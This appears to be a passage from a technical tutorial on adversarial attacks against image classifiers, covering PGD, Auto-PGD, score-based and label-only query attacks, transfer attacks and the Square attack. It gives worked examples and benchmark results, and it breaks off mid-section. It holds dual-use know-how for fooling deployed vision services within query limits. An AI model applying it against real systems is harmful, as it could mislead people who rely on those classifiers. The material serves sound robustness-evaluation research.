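Suppose a picture has a single coordinate, and changing it by δ raises the loss by 4δ − 40δ². The slope is then 4 − 80δ. At the original picture the slope is 4, so FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.1 moves to δ = 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.4, but the actual gain is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 because the step overshoots the peak at δ = 0.05.

An attack with steps of 0.025 first moves to δ = 0.025, where the gain is 0.075 and the slope is still 2. The second step reaches δ = 0.05, where the gain is 0.1 and the slope is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays at this point, which has the highest gain in the box and uses half of the allowed perturbation.

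A real image has thousands of coordinates, and the curve of the loss along each one shifts as the others change. Recomputing the gradient after each step accounts for both this shift and the change in slope along each curve.

### The basic iterative method

The simplest iterative attack, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method, applies FGSM again and again with a small step size α:

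x_0 = x

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Clipping again enforces both the budget and the valid pixel range. For ImageNet, the basic iterative method sets α to one level out of 255 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in levels. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, so a coordinate can reach the edge of the box with a few steps left over. The targeted form repeats targeted FGSM in the same way.

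The table gives the top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures whose highest-scoring class is correct) of Inception v3 networks with standard training:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

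At ε = 8, repeating the step towards the least likely class cuts accuracy from 27.2% to 1.8%. With repeated steps, increasing ε also lowers accuracy, as it should. The untargeted form is much weaker and leaves accuracy at 26.4%. The model isn't robust on the pictures it still classifies correctly, because the targeted form finds adversarial examples for nearly all of them within the same bound. More steps are therefore not enough if the attack optimizes the wrong function.

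### PGD and its settings

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the basic iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of minimising a function within a permitted set. The attack minimises the negative of the loss, so the loss goes up in spite of the name. Their version also starts from a random point:

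1. Add an independent random number between −ε and +ε to each coordinate, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move each coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the point back into the box by clipping.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.
6. If the budget allows restarts, begin again from a new random point. The attack succeeds on the picture if any run does.

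With step size α and T steps, a coordinate can move at most αT. It must move ε to reach the edge of the box from the original image, and it may need to move nearly 2ε to reach the far side from a random start. A larger αT leaves room for the coordinate to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps together cover too little of the budget. Ten steps of 0.01, for example, cover only a third of a budget of 0.3, while FGSM uses all of it. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, follows up an earlier test by the same team in which PGD did worse than FGSM. With the number of steps fixed at ten, PGD became stronger with each increase in step size from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook FGSM at 0.05. The paper attributes the effect to standardised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for images. The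 paper recommends setting the step size α to ε/T, which lets a coordinate reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign.

In most published settings, the step sizes add up to more than ε. *DRIFT* (2025) tests its proposed defence with 40 steps of ε/10. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 and reports that the loss levelled off before the last step.

| Source | Step size | Steps | Reach |
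|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, for training | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, for testing | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| *DRIFT*, ε = 4/255 | ε/10 | 40 | 4ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ε = 0.1 and 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

The random start moves the attack away from the original picture, where the gradient may be uninformative. It also makes restarts worthwhile, since runs from the same point would all be identical. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps to 89.3%. The last attack used 2,000 gradients per picture, 50 times as many as the first,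 and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more.

If the total number of gradients is fixed, restarts can even weaken the attack. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divided 100 steps in different ways on six robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Five runs of 20 steps left accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than a single run of 100. They used their own attack, which shrinks its step size as it runs, so it may work poorly in very short runs.

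### How close PGD comes to the best gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks of the same wide design at ε = 8/255, with these accuracies:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Taking twenty steps instead of one lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by a further 29 points, but the adversarially trained network's by only 10. This agrees with the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training makes the loss less curved around the data, since a single step works best where the loss is nearly linear. Adding a small random move before FGSM lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1% but raised the adversarially trained network's from 56.1% to 60.3%. For the adversarially trained network,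 the gradient at the original image evidently already gave a good attack direction, and the random move wasted some of the allowed perturbation.

The loss has many separate peaks, so a run of PGD might stop at a low one and miss a much higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, continuing until the loss levelled off. For each picture, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the latter.

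The runs reached different local maxima of the loss. Their end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss was lower in the middle of the straight line between two of them. The box therefore contains many local maxima with similar loss values. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient, will find much better points than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist but argued that gradient methods would have difficulty finding them. They compared this with cryptography, which also assumes an adversary with limited computing power.

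The experiment shows that PGD is consistent, but not that it is nearly optimal. All 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same kind of step, so a fault they shared would not show up as differences between their results. Runs that reach similar losses can also end with different labels. If the loss maxima around an image lie close to the class boundary, one run may change the predicted label while another just fails to.

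Later tests on this network have supported the conjecture fairly well. Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% for the public version, and their AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. AutoAttack lowered the reported figures for several other defences by more than 30 percentage points, often because the original attacks had relied on misleading gradients.

### Cycles

A signed step has the same length whether the slope is steep or almost flat, so it can't settle on a peak that lies between two of the points it lands on. In the one-coordinate example, steps of 0.03 take δ to 0.03 and then to 0.06, past the peak at 0.05. The slope at 0.06 is negative, so the next step returns δ to 0.03, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points without reaching the peak.

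Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD often gets stuck in a loop like this on pictures whose classification it cannot change. Plain PGD is deterministic after its start, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps. They observed the loops on the surface of the box, where clipping keeps pushing the picture back. A picture is on the surface as soon as one coordinate reaches its limit, so the other coordinates can still move back and forth as in the example.

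Their method stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one repeats. On 12 robust models from RobustBench, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, it gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD. It saved between 1.7% and 96.4% of the gradient steps, and about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models. For pictures that PGD caused to be misclassified, the median number of steps was only two or three, so nearly all the computation in a long evaluation goes into pictures that withstand the attack.

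### Auto-PGD, step by step

Croce and Hein had proposed a different remedy in 2020: shrinking the step when progress stalls. They objected that PGD with a fixed step size need not converge, that its loss levels off early regardless of how many steps remain, and that it does not adjust to whether the loss is rising. In their Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the total number of steps, N.

1. Set the step size η to 2ε.
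2. Compute a trial point with an ordinary PGD step: z = clip( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).
3. Combine it with the previous move: x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_{t−1}) ). The very first step has no previous move and goes straight to z.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve η if either of two conditions holds, and continue from the recorded best point. Otherwise, carry on with the same η.

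The box is 2ε wide, so a signed step of 2ε from any point inside it ends at a corner after clipping, provided no gradient component is exactly zero. The early trial points therefore range over the whole box, and later ones refine what the attack has found.

The 0.25 term is momentum, which carries part of the last move into the next and so damps the swings in which plain PGD gets stuck. Suppose a coordinate has just gone from 96 to 100 and η is 4 levels. If the loss still rises with this coordinate, the trial value is 104 and the coordinate moves there, 3 levels from the gradient step and 1 from momentum. If the slope has changed sign, the trial value is 96, but the coordinate moves only to 98, because the gradient step takes it down 3 levels and momentum takes it up 1.

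The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores with large steps for a long period before the checks become frequent.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size η if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which at step 22 means 16 or fewer. The second is that η did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. This catches a case that the first condition misses, where the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and drops back on the fourth, so 75% of the steps succeed with no net increase in the loss.

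In the one-coordinate example, the better of the two points in the loop is δ = 0.06, with a gain of 0.096. Ignoring momentum, the attack reaches δ = 0.045, with a gain of 0.099, if it halves its step to 0.015 and restarts from that point. Halving the step again takes it to δ = 0.0525, with a gain of 0.09975, close to the maximum of 0.1.

### How much Auto-PGD gains

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. They tested six versions of fixed-step PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models. This is a demanding comparison because the best version differed between models, so a user would have had to try all six to find it.

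Auto-PGD was only modestly stronger on average, leaving 54.00% accuracy compared with 54.84% for the best fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Changing the loss mattered more. With the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to withstand rescaling of the logits, Auto-PGD left 48.53%. Fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD mainly on models with misleading gradients, where steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search.

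On stronger recent models, the two methods nearly tie. Xie and colleagues ran both for 100 steps on 29 of the top models on RobustBench. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more on 26 of them, but the difference was never more than 0.41 percentage points.

Doldo and colleagues claim that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than Auto-PGD. They tested both on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and on four of these Auto-PGD left accuracy 7 to 12 points higher than PGD did. For one of the four, a CIFAR-10 model by Yair Carmon and colleagues, the reported accuracy was 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on that model using Auto-PGD with the same loss and fewer steps, so the large gaps probably come from a fault in Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD runs. On the other three models the two methods differed by at most a little over one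 point, in line with the near tie that Xie and colleagues found.

### Later variants

Many iterative attacks change the direction of the step instead of its length. The momentum iterative method, an older variant that *DRIFT* tests, adds each new gradient to a running total and steps along the sign of the total. A related attack in the same tests also averages gradients over several nearby points to make the direction steadier.

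The Frank–Wolfe method does without projection. At each step it picks the corner of the box that the current gradient favours, v = ε · sign(∇L), and moves part of the way there:

δ_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) δ_k + γ_k v, with γ_k = 2/(k + 2)

Any point between two points in the box is also in the box, so nothing needs clipping back to the budget. At k = 0 the fraction γ is 1, so the first step is exactly FGSM. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) reports that Frank-Wolfe beat PGD on a CIFAR-10 network, reducing accuracy to 92.08%, compared with 94.19% for PGD, after ten steps at the largest budget tested. Those figures are for an L1 budget, which caps the sum of all the changes and makes projection harder to compute. Projection onto the L-infinity box is just clipping, so avoiding it saves less work. The paper's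 accuracy tables compare Frank-Wolfe with PGD only under L1 budgets, so they don't show whether it does better within the L-infinity box.

The clearest improvement over PGD and Auto-PGD under an L-infinity bound has come from changing the loss. Xie and colleagues maximise the probability margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus that of the true class. If a model gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "truck", the margin is −0.43. The margin is positive exactly when the model's label is wrong, a guarantee that cross-entropy does not give. Used in PGD or Auto-PGD, this loss lowered the measured robust accuracy of the 29 models by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points compared with the best of three older losses, with the largest reductions on ImageNet.

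The complete method, the Probability Margin Attack, spends 25 steps on only one of the two probabilities, then 75 on the full margin. Within each stage, the step size falls from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve, regardless of the loss. The attack lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.22 points more than the strongest rival single attack. It came within 0.4 points of the full AutoAttack on every model, and in a timing test on one ImageNet model it took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack. Replacing the signed step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each coordinate, made the attack weaker in every comparison.

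PGD and Auto-PGD are still the usual choices. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* calls PGD arguably the most widely used first-order attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents Auto-PGD as the solution to PGD's difficulties. Researchers with little computing power tend to run fewer steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs Auto-PGD for 40 steps instead of 100 and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5% above those on the RobustBench leaderboard, so they can be compared with one another but not with the leaderboard.

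## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker without the model's weights cannot run PGD or Auto-PGD directly. A score-based attack can still compute the loss of any image from the model's output probabilities, and use it to estimate the gradient or to search the corners of the L-infinity box. A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label, so it has to search for where the label changes.

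### Estimating the gradient from scores

Two queries are enough to measure the slope of the loss along one coordinate. The attacker raises the coordinate by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two points:

g_i ≈ ( L(x + h·e_i, y) − L(x − h·e_i, y) ) / 2h

Here e_i is 1 at coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. This is a two-sided finite difference, so it takes two queries per coordinate. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 coordinates, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would need about six million. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, a single gradient takes 2.8 hours.

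Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by measuring slopes along random directions instead of single coordinates. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a technique for optimising a function without its gradient. The attacker draws n directions u_j, each a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and queries the model a short distance σ either way along each one. The estimate is

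ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ ( L(x + σu_j, y) − L(x − σu_j, y) ) u_j

The sum adds each direction along which the loss rises and subtracts each one along which it falls. PGD then uses the sign of ĝ instead of the sign of the true gradient.

The four-pixel classifier used to illustrate FGSM has weights (2, −1, 1, −3) and gives the image a score of 0.7 for "cat". The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.15. In this simplified example, the random directions contain only +1 and −1, and the attacker draws (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The slopes of the score along them are 5 and −1. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (2, 3, 3, −3), which has the right sign for three of the four weights. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.15 against the estimated sign, the score falls to −0.05 and the label changes to "dog". This estimate took four queries, compared with eight for finite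 differences.

FGSM can also fool large networks when many of the signs are wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, ran it on ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05, copying a random 20% of the signs from the true gradient and setting the rest at random. The network misclassified more than 60% of the pictures. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, counted only pictures that the network had classified correctly beforehand. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, copying the signs of the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes caused the network to misclassify about 70% of those pictures.

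NES therefore works with very rough estimates. Ilyas and colleagues spent 50 queries on each gradient and attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05, each with a random target class. They succeeded on 99.2%, with a median of 11,550 queries. Two-sided finite differences would have needed 536,406 queries for a single gradient on the same network, which takes 299×299 pictures.

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES nearly matches least squares, the optimal estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice the attacker knows two things about it. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, with a cosine similarity between successive gradients of about 0.9 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). It also tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so averaging it over square tiles roughly preserves its direction.

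The Bandits attack uses both facts. It is named after bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss from the action just taken. The attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour channel. In each round it makes two variants of v, one by adding a small random change and the other by subtracting it, and queries the picture moved along each. It then shifts v towards the variant that gave the higher loss, moves the picture a step along v, and carries v into the next round. Each step takes two queries instead of 50. According to Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, tiling reduces the number of values to estimate on ImageNet by a factor of about 36.

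With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, untargeted NES failed on 22.2% of ImageNet pictures. Carrying v over between steps reduced the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding the tiles reduced it to 4.6%. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the two changes together reduced the average number of queries from 1,735 to 703. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. Wang (2022) reran both attacks on 1,000 pictures in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* and measured failure rates of 13.2% for NES and 8.4% for Bandits.

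Consensus-based optimisation is an alternative to NES that also uses a cloud of sample points. It moves many candidate images towards their weighted average, giving better candidates more weight, and adds random noise to keep them exploring. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, found that it could beat NES on easier tasks, such as untargeted attacks on ImageNet, but did worst of the methods they tried on targeted ImageNet attacks.

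### Searching the corners of the box

In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 until it converged and found that most coordinates of the perturbation ended at +ε or −ε. If good perturbations lie at corners of the L-infinity ball, the attacker needs to find only the sign of each coordinate, not how steep the loss is. There are far too many corners to try them all, so the search has to change many signs at once.

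Their Parsimonious attack begins with large blocks. On ImageNet it works as follows:

1. Divide a 256×256 perturbation into blocks of 32×32 pixels in each colour channel, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks, and set them all to −ε. (The attack stretches the perturbation to the size of the picture.)
2. For each block, query the model with that block flipped to +ε and record the gain in loss.
3. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again, since earlier flips may have changed it. If it still beats the next block's recorded gain and is positive, keep the flip. Otherwise put the block back in the queue with its new value.
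4. When no flip to +ε helps any more, test in the same way whether flipping any block back to −ε helps.
5. Split every block into four and repeat with the finer grid, starting from the signs found so far.

The attack stops as soon as the label changes, which usually happens while the blocks are still large. In practice it processes 64 blocks at a time, so it can start flipping before it has measured them all.

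Step 3 saves queries by remeasuring only the most promising block. This is safe if gains shrink as more blocks are flipped, a property called submodularity. The loss is not strictly submodular. In a two-pixel counterexample by Moon and colleagues, the first flip raises the loss by 0.57 and the second by 1.43. But the loss is close enough to submodular for the search to work. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the attack succeeded on 48.0% of pictures within 20,000 queries, compared with 38.6% for Bandits, 29.5% for NES and 47.2% for a single white-box run of PGD with 20 steps.

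The Parsimonious attack does not always match PGD. On an ordinary ImageNet network at ε = 0.01, PGD succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures and the Parsimonious attack on 81.3% within 10,000 queries. A model can therefore look safer under a query attack than it is. Bandits and NES did worse still, at 72.4% and 48.2%, even though Moon and colleagues had retuned both for this budget. The Parsimonious attack has only one setting, the initial block size.

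SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, has no settings to tune. It starts from any corner, flips all the signs and keeps the change if the loss is at least as high as before. It then does the same with the first half of the coordinates, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates. On the four-pixel picture, with all four signs positive at the start, the search runs like this:

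| Query | Signs tested | Score for "cat" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start | + + + + | 0.55 | keep |
| 2, flip all | − − − − | 0.85 | undo |
| 3, flip first half | − − + + | 0.25 | keep |
| 4, flip second half | − − − − | 0.85 | undo |
| 5, flip pixel 1 | + − + + | 0.85 | undo |
| 6, flip pixel 2 | − + + + | −0.05 | keep, label is now "dog" |

Flipping the signs in a group raises the loss if the coordinates with wrong signs have a larger total slope, in absolute value, than those with right signs. The attack keeps the flip if the loss rises. A full pass takes about 2d queries. If the loss is close to linear within the box, the pass ends at a corner at least as good as the one FGSM picks. For large pictures, 2d queries are too many, but the attack rarely needs that many. At ε = 0.3, it fooled an ordinary MNIST network on every picture, with an average of 12 queries.

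SignHunter also comes close to white-box PGD on robust models. In a public challenge that Mądry and colleagues set with a hidden, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SignHunter lowered the network's accuracy to 47.16% with 5,000 queries per picture, and PGD lowered it to 45.71% with 200 gradients per picture. However, SignHunter groups consecutive coordinates in a list, regardless of shapes in the picture. The Square attack also moves between corners, but it flips square patches at random positions.

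### Attacks that see only the label

Without scores, an attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to an image, because the label changes only if the image is near the boundary between two labels. The Boundary attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the original. The starting image can be pure noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture of the target class for a targeted one.

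At each step, the attack first moves sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original, and checks the label. If the image is still adversarial, the attack moves slightly towards the original and checks again. It discards any move that restores the correct label. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image adversarial, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do. On ImageNet the final L2 distances were comparable to those of gradient attacks. However, label-only attacks of that period could need up to a million queries per image, according to Moon and colleagues.

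The Boundary attack learns nothing from the moves it throws away. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses them to estimate a direction:

1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the adversarial image and the original: query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat.
2. Query many copies of this point, each displaced slightly in a random direction. Add up the directions that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the right one. The result points roughly straight into the misclassified region.
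3. Step that way, using only the signs of the entries in the L-infinity version.
4. Return to the boundary by another binary search towards the original, and repeat from step 2.

Step 2 works only near the boundary, because elsewhere all the copies get the same label and the sum is noise. The comparison *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump achieves smaller perturbations and higher success rates than the Boundary attack.

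RayS searches over corners using only the model's labels. It considers only directions of +1 and −1, and for each one it finds how far the picture must move before the label changes. It then flips blocks of signs, first halves, then quarters and so on, and keeps a flip if this distance shrinks. For the four-pixel picture, ignoring the valid range, the distance is 0.70 with all signs positive, 0.23 after flipping the first half and 0.14 after also flipping pixel 2, which is within the budget of 0.15.

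Measuring each distance by binary search takes several queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these queries by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label there, that direction is better, and the attack does not need to measure the exact distance for either.

### A hard-label attack of 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, introduce DPAttack, a decision-based (also called "hard-label") attack with a better starting direction. RayS and *ADBA* begin with all signs positive. DPAttack splits the original picture into small blocks, separates each block into coarse and fine patterns with the transform used in JPEG files, and measures how strongly each pattern varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same mix of patterns and uses the signs of that noise as its starting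 direction. These steps need no queries. On a ResNet-50 network for ImageNet, the average distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for the RayS start.

DPAttack also chooses its groups differently. The starting direction contains runs of coordinates with the same sign, which fixed halves and quarters would split. DPAttack flips whole runs, which reduces the search from about 150,000 coordinates to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the block size.

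The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, measured on 200 pictures:

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | *ADBA* | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

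Most of DPAttack's advantage comes in the first hundred queries. By 1,000 queries, it leads *ADBA* by eight pictures out of 200. This version spends about 15 queries choosing a block size for each picture. With a block size fixed in advance, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of the pictures within ten queries, but Liu and colleagues had picked the size that did best in their own tests. The perturbation bound of 0.05 is also large. It equals almost 13 levels out of 255, about three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

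On adversarially trained networks, DPAttack's lead was small. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On CIFAR-10, all three succeeded on 20% to 21%. The better start seems to help most where the boundary is already close. Commercial services were easier to attack. At ε = 0.05, DPAttack changed the label on Google's service for every test picture, using 19 queries on average, while ADBA did so for 53%.

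### Rounding, rate limits and random outputs

Gradient estimation needs finely graded scores. In the ImageNet test of NES, σ was 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. If a service accepts only 8-bit images, rounding leaves about 19 in 20 coordinates unchanged. If it also rounds probabilities to whole percentages, most pairs of queries return the same number and the estimated slope is zero. A larger σ reduces the effect of rounding but makes the slope estimate less accurate. Attacks that search corners change whole blocks by 2ε, so they should still work with coarse scores until the blocks become small.

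Many services return scores for only a few labels, so the target class may not be on the list. Ilyas and colleagues started from a picture of the target class and shrank the box around the original while keeping the target on the list. When the model returned only the top label and its score, they succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach to make Google's service label a photograph of skiers "dog", at ε = 0.1. When they hid the score as well, they replaced it with the share of 50 slightly noisy copies that kept the target label. The success rate was then 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

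At Google's old limit of 1,800 requests a minute, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, while 100 queries take about three seconds. Queries can also be expensive. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. An operator can also watch for long runs of nearly identical pictures. Label-only attacks need the least access, but for years such limits affected them most, so results at 50 or 100 queries are important.

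Random outputs, for example from a network that switches off some units at random for each query, make all of these methods less reliable. NES divides each difference in loss by 2σ, or 0.002, so a random error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 5 in the slope. Averaging over more directions reduces the error but requires more queries. In a search over corners, a randomly high score can make the attack accept a bad flip and then compare later flips with that inflated score. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to be less sensitive to randomness. However, HopSkipJump's binary search treats every label as correct, so one wrong label can make it continue in the wrong half of its search range. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs.

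### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples with a white-box attack on a substitute model and submits them to the target. Making the examples requires no queries to the target unless the attacker uses it to label the substitute's training data. Training a good substitute takes suitable data and computing power, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that this is particularly demanding for ImageNet. Transfer attacks are also less reliable, especially when targeted. In one test that Ilyas and colleagues cite, only 18% of targeted examples made on a group of ImageNet models worked against Clarifai's service. Against the hidden CIFAR-10 network, the best transfer attack submitted by February 2019 reduced accuracy only to 63.39%, 16 points higher than SignHunter left it. Developers can also train against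 transferred examples. One ImageNet network trained this way had an error rate of 33.4% under a series of transfer attacks, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly raised it to 90.75% with 1,000 queries per picture.

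## The Square attack

The Square attack searches the corners of the L-infinity box, as the Parsimonious attack and SignHunter do, but without a fixed grid or order. Each step repaints one square of the perturbation, at a random position and in a random colour, and keeps the change only if it moves the model's scores towards a mistake. This method of keeping only the random changes that help is called random search. Rastrigin introduced it in 1963, and Andriushchenko and colleagues built the Square attack on it in 2019. The attack never computes or estimates a gradient, so it can succeed where misleading gradients stop PGD, which is why AutoAttack includes it.

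### The algorithm

The attack scores each picture by its margin loss, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. The cat picture, with logits 2, 1 and 0, has a margin of 1, and the altered version, with logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, has a margin of −0.3. A negative margin means a wrong label, so this attack minimizes its loss. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin, because log p_y − log p_k equals z_y − z_k.

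The L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Start with vertical stripes. For each column of pixels and each colour channel, draw +ε or −ε at random and add it to the whole column. Clip the result to the valid range, query the model and record the margin.
2. If the margin is negative, stop.
3. Take the current side length h from a schedule, and pick a random position at which an h×h square fits inside the picture.
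4. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and add +2ε or −2ε to every coordinate of that channel inside the square.
5. Clip every coordinate to within ε of the original and to the valid range.
6. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the recorded one, keep the new picture and record its margin. Otherwise, go back to the previous picture.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.

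The update is 2ε because the box is 2ε wide. With a budget of 8 levels and an original value of 100, a coordinate is at either 92 or 108. Adding 16 takes 92 to 108 and 108 to 124, which clipping brings back to 108. Each step therefore gives the whole square the same sign within each channel, whatever was there before. With three channels, the square can have one of eight colours. The picture stays at a corner of the box, except where a coordinate is close to black or full intensity.

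The four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 1, −3) and ε = 0.15 can illustrate the attack. The pixels form two rows of two, with the first two weights in the top row. If both stripes start with a positive perturbation, the score for "cat" is 0.55. Suppose the first square makes the perturbation positive at the bottom left pixel. It is already positive there, so nothing changes and the query is wasted. The second square makes it negative at the bottom right pixel, which raises the score to 1.45, so the attack discards the change. The third makes it negative at the top left pixel, which lowers the score to −0.05 and changes the label to "dog". The attack stops after four queries, including one for the starting stripes.

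Later squares can overlap and overwrite earlier ones, so the attack can correct a poor early choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues contrast this with SimBA, another random search attack, which adds small changes along perpendicular directions and can't correct an earlier change with a later one.

### The schedule of square sizes

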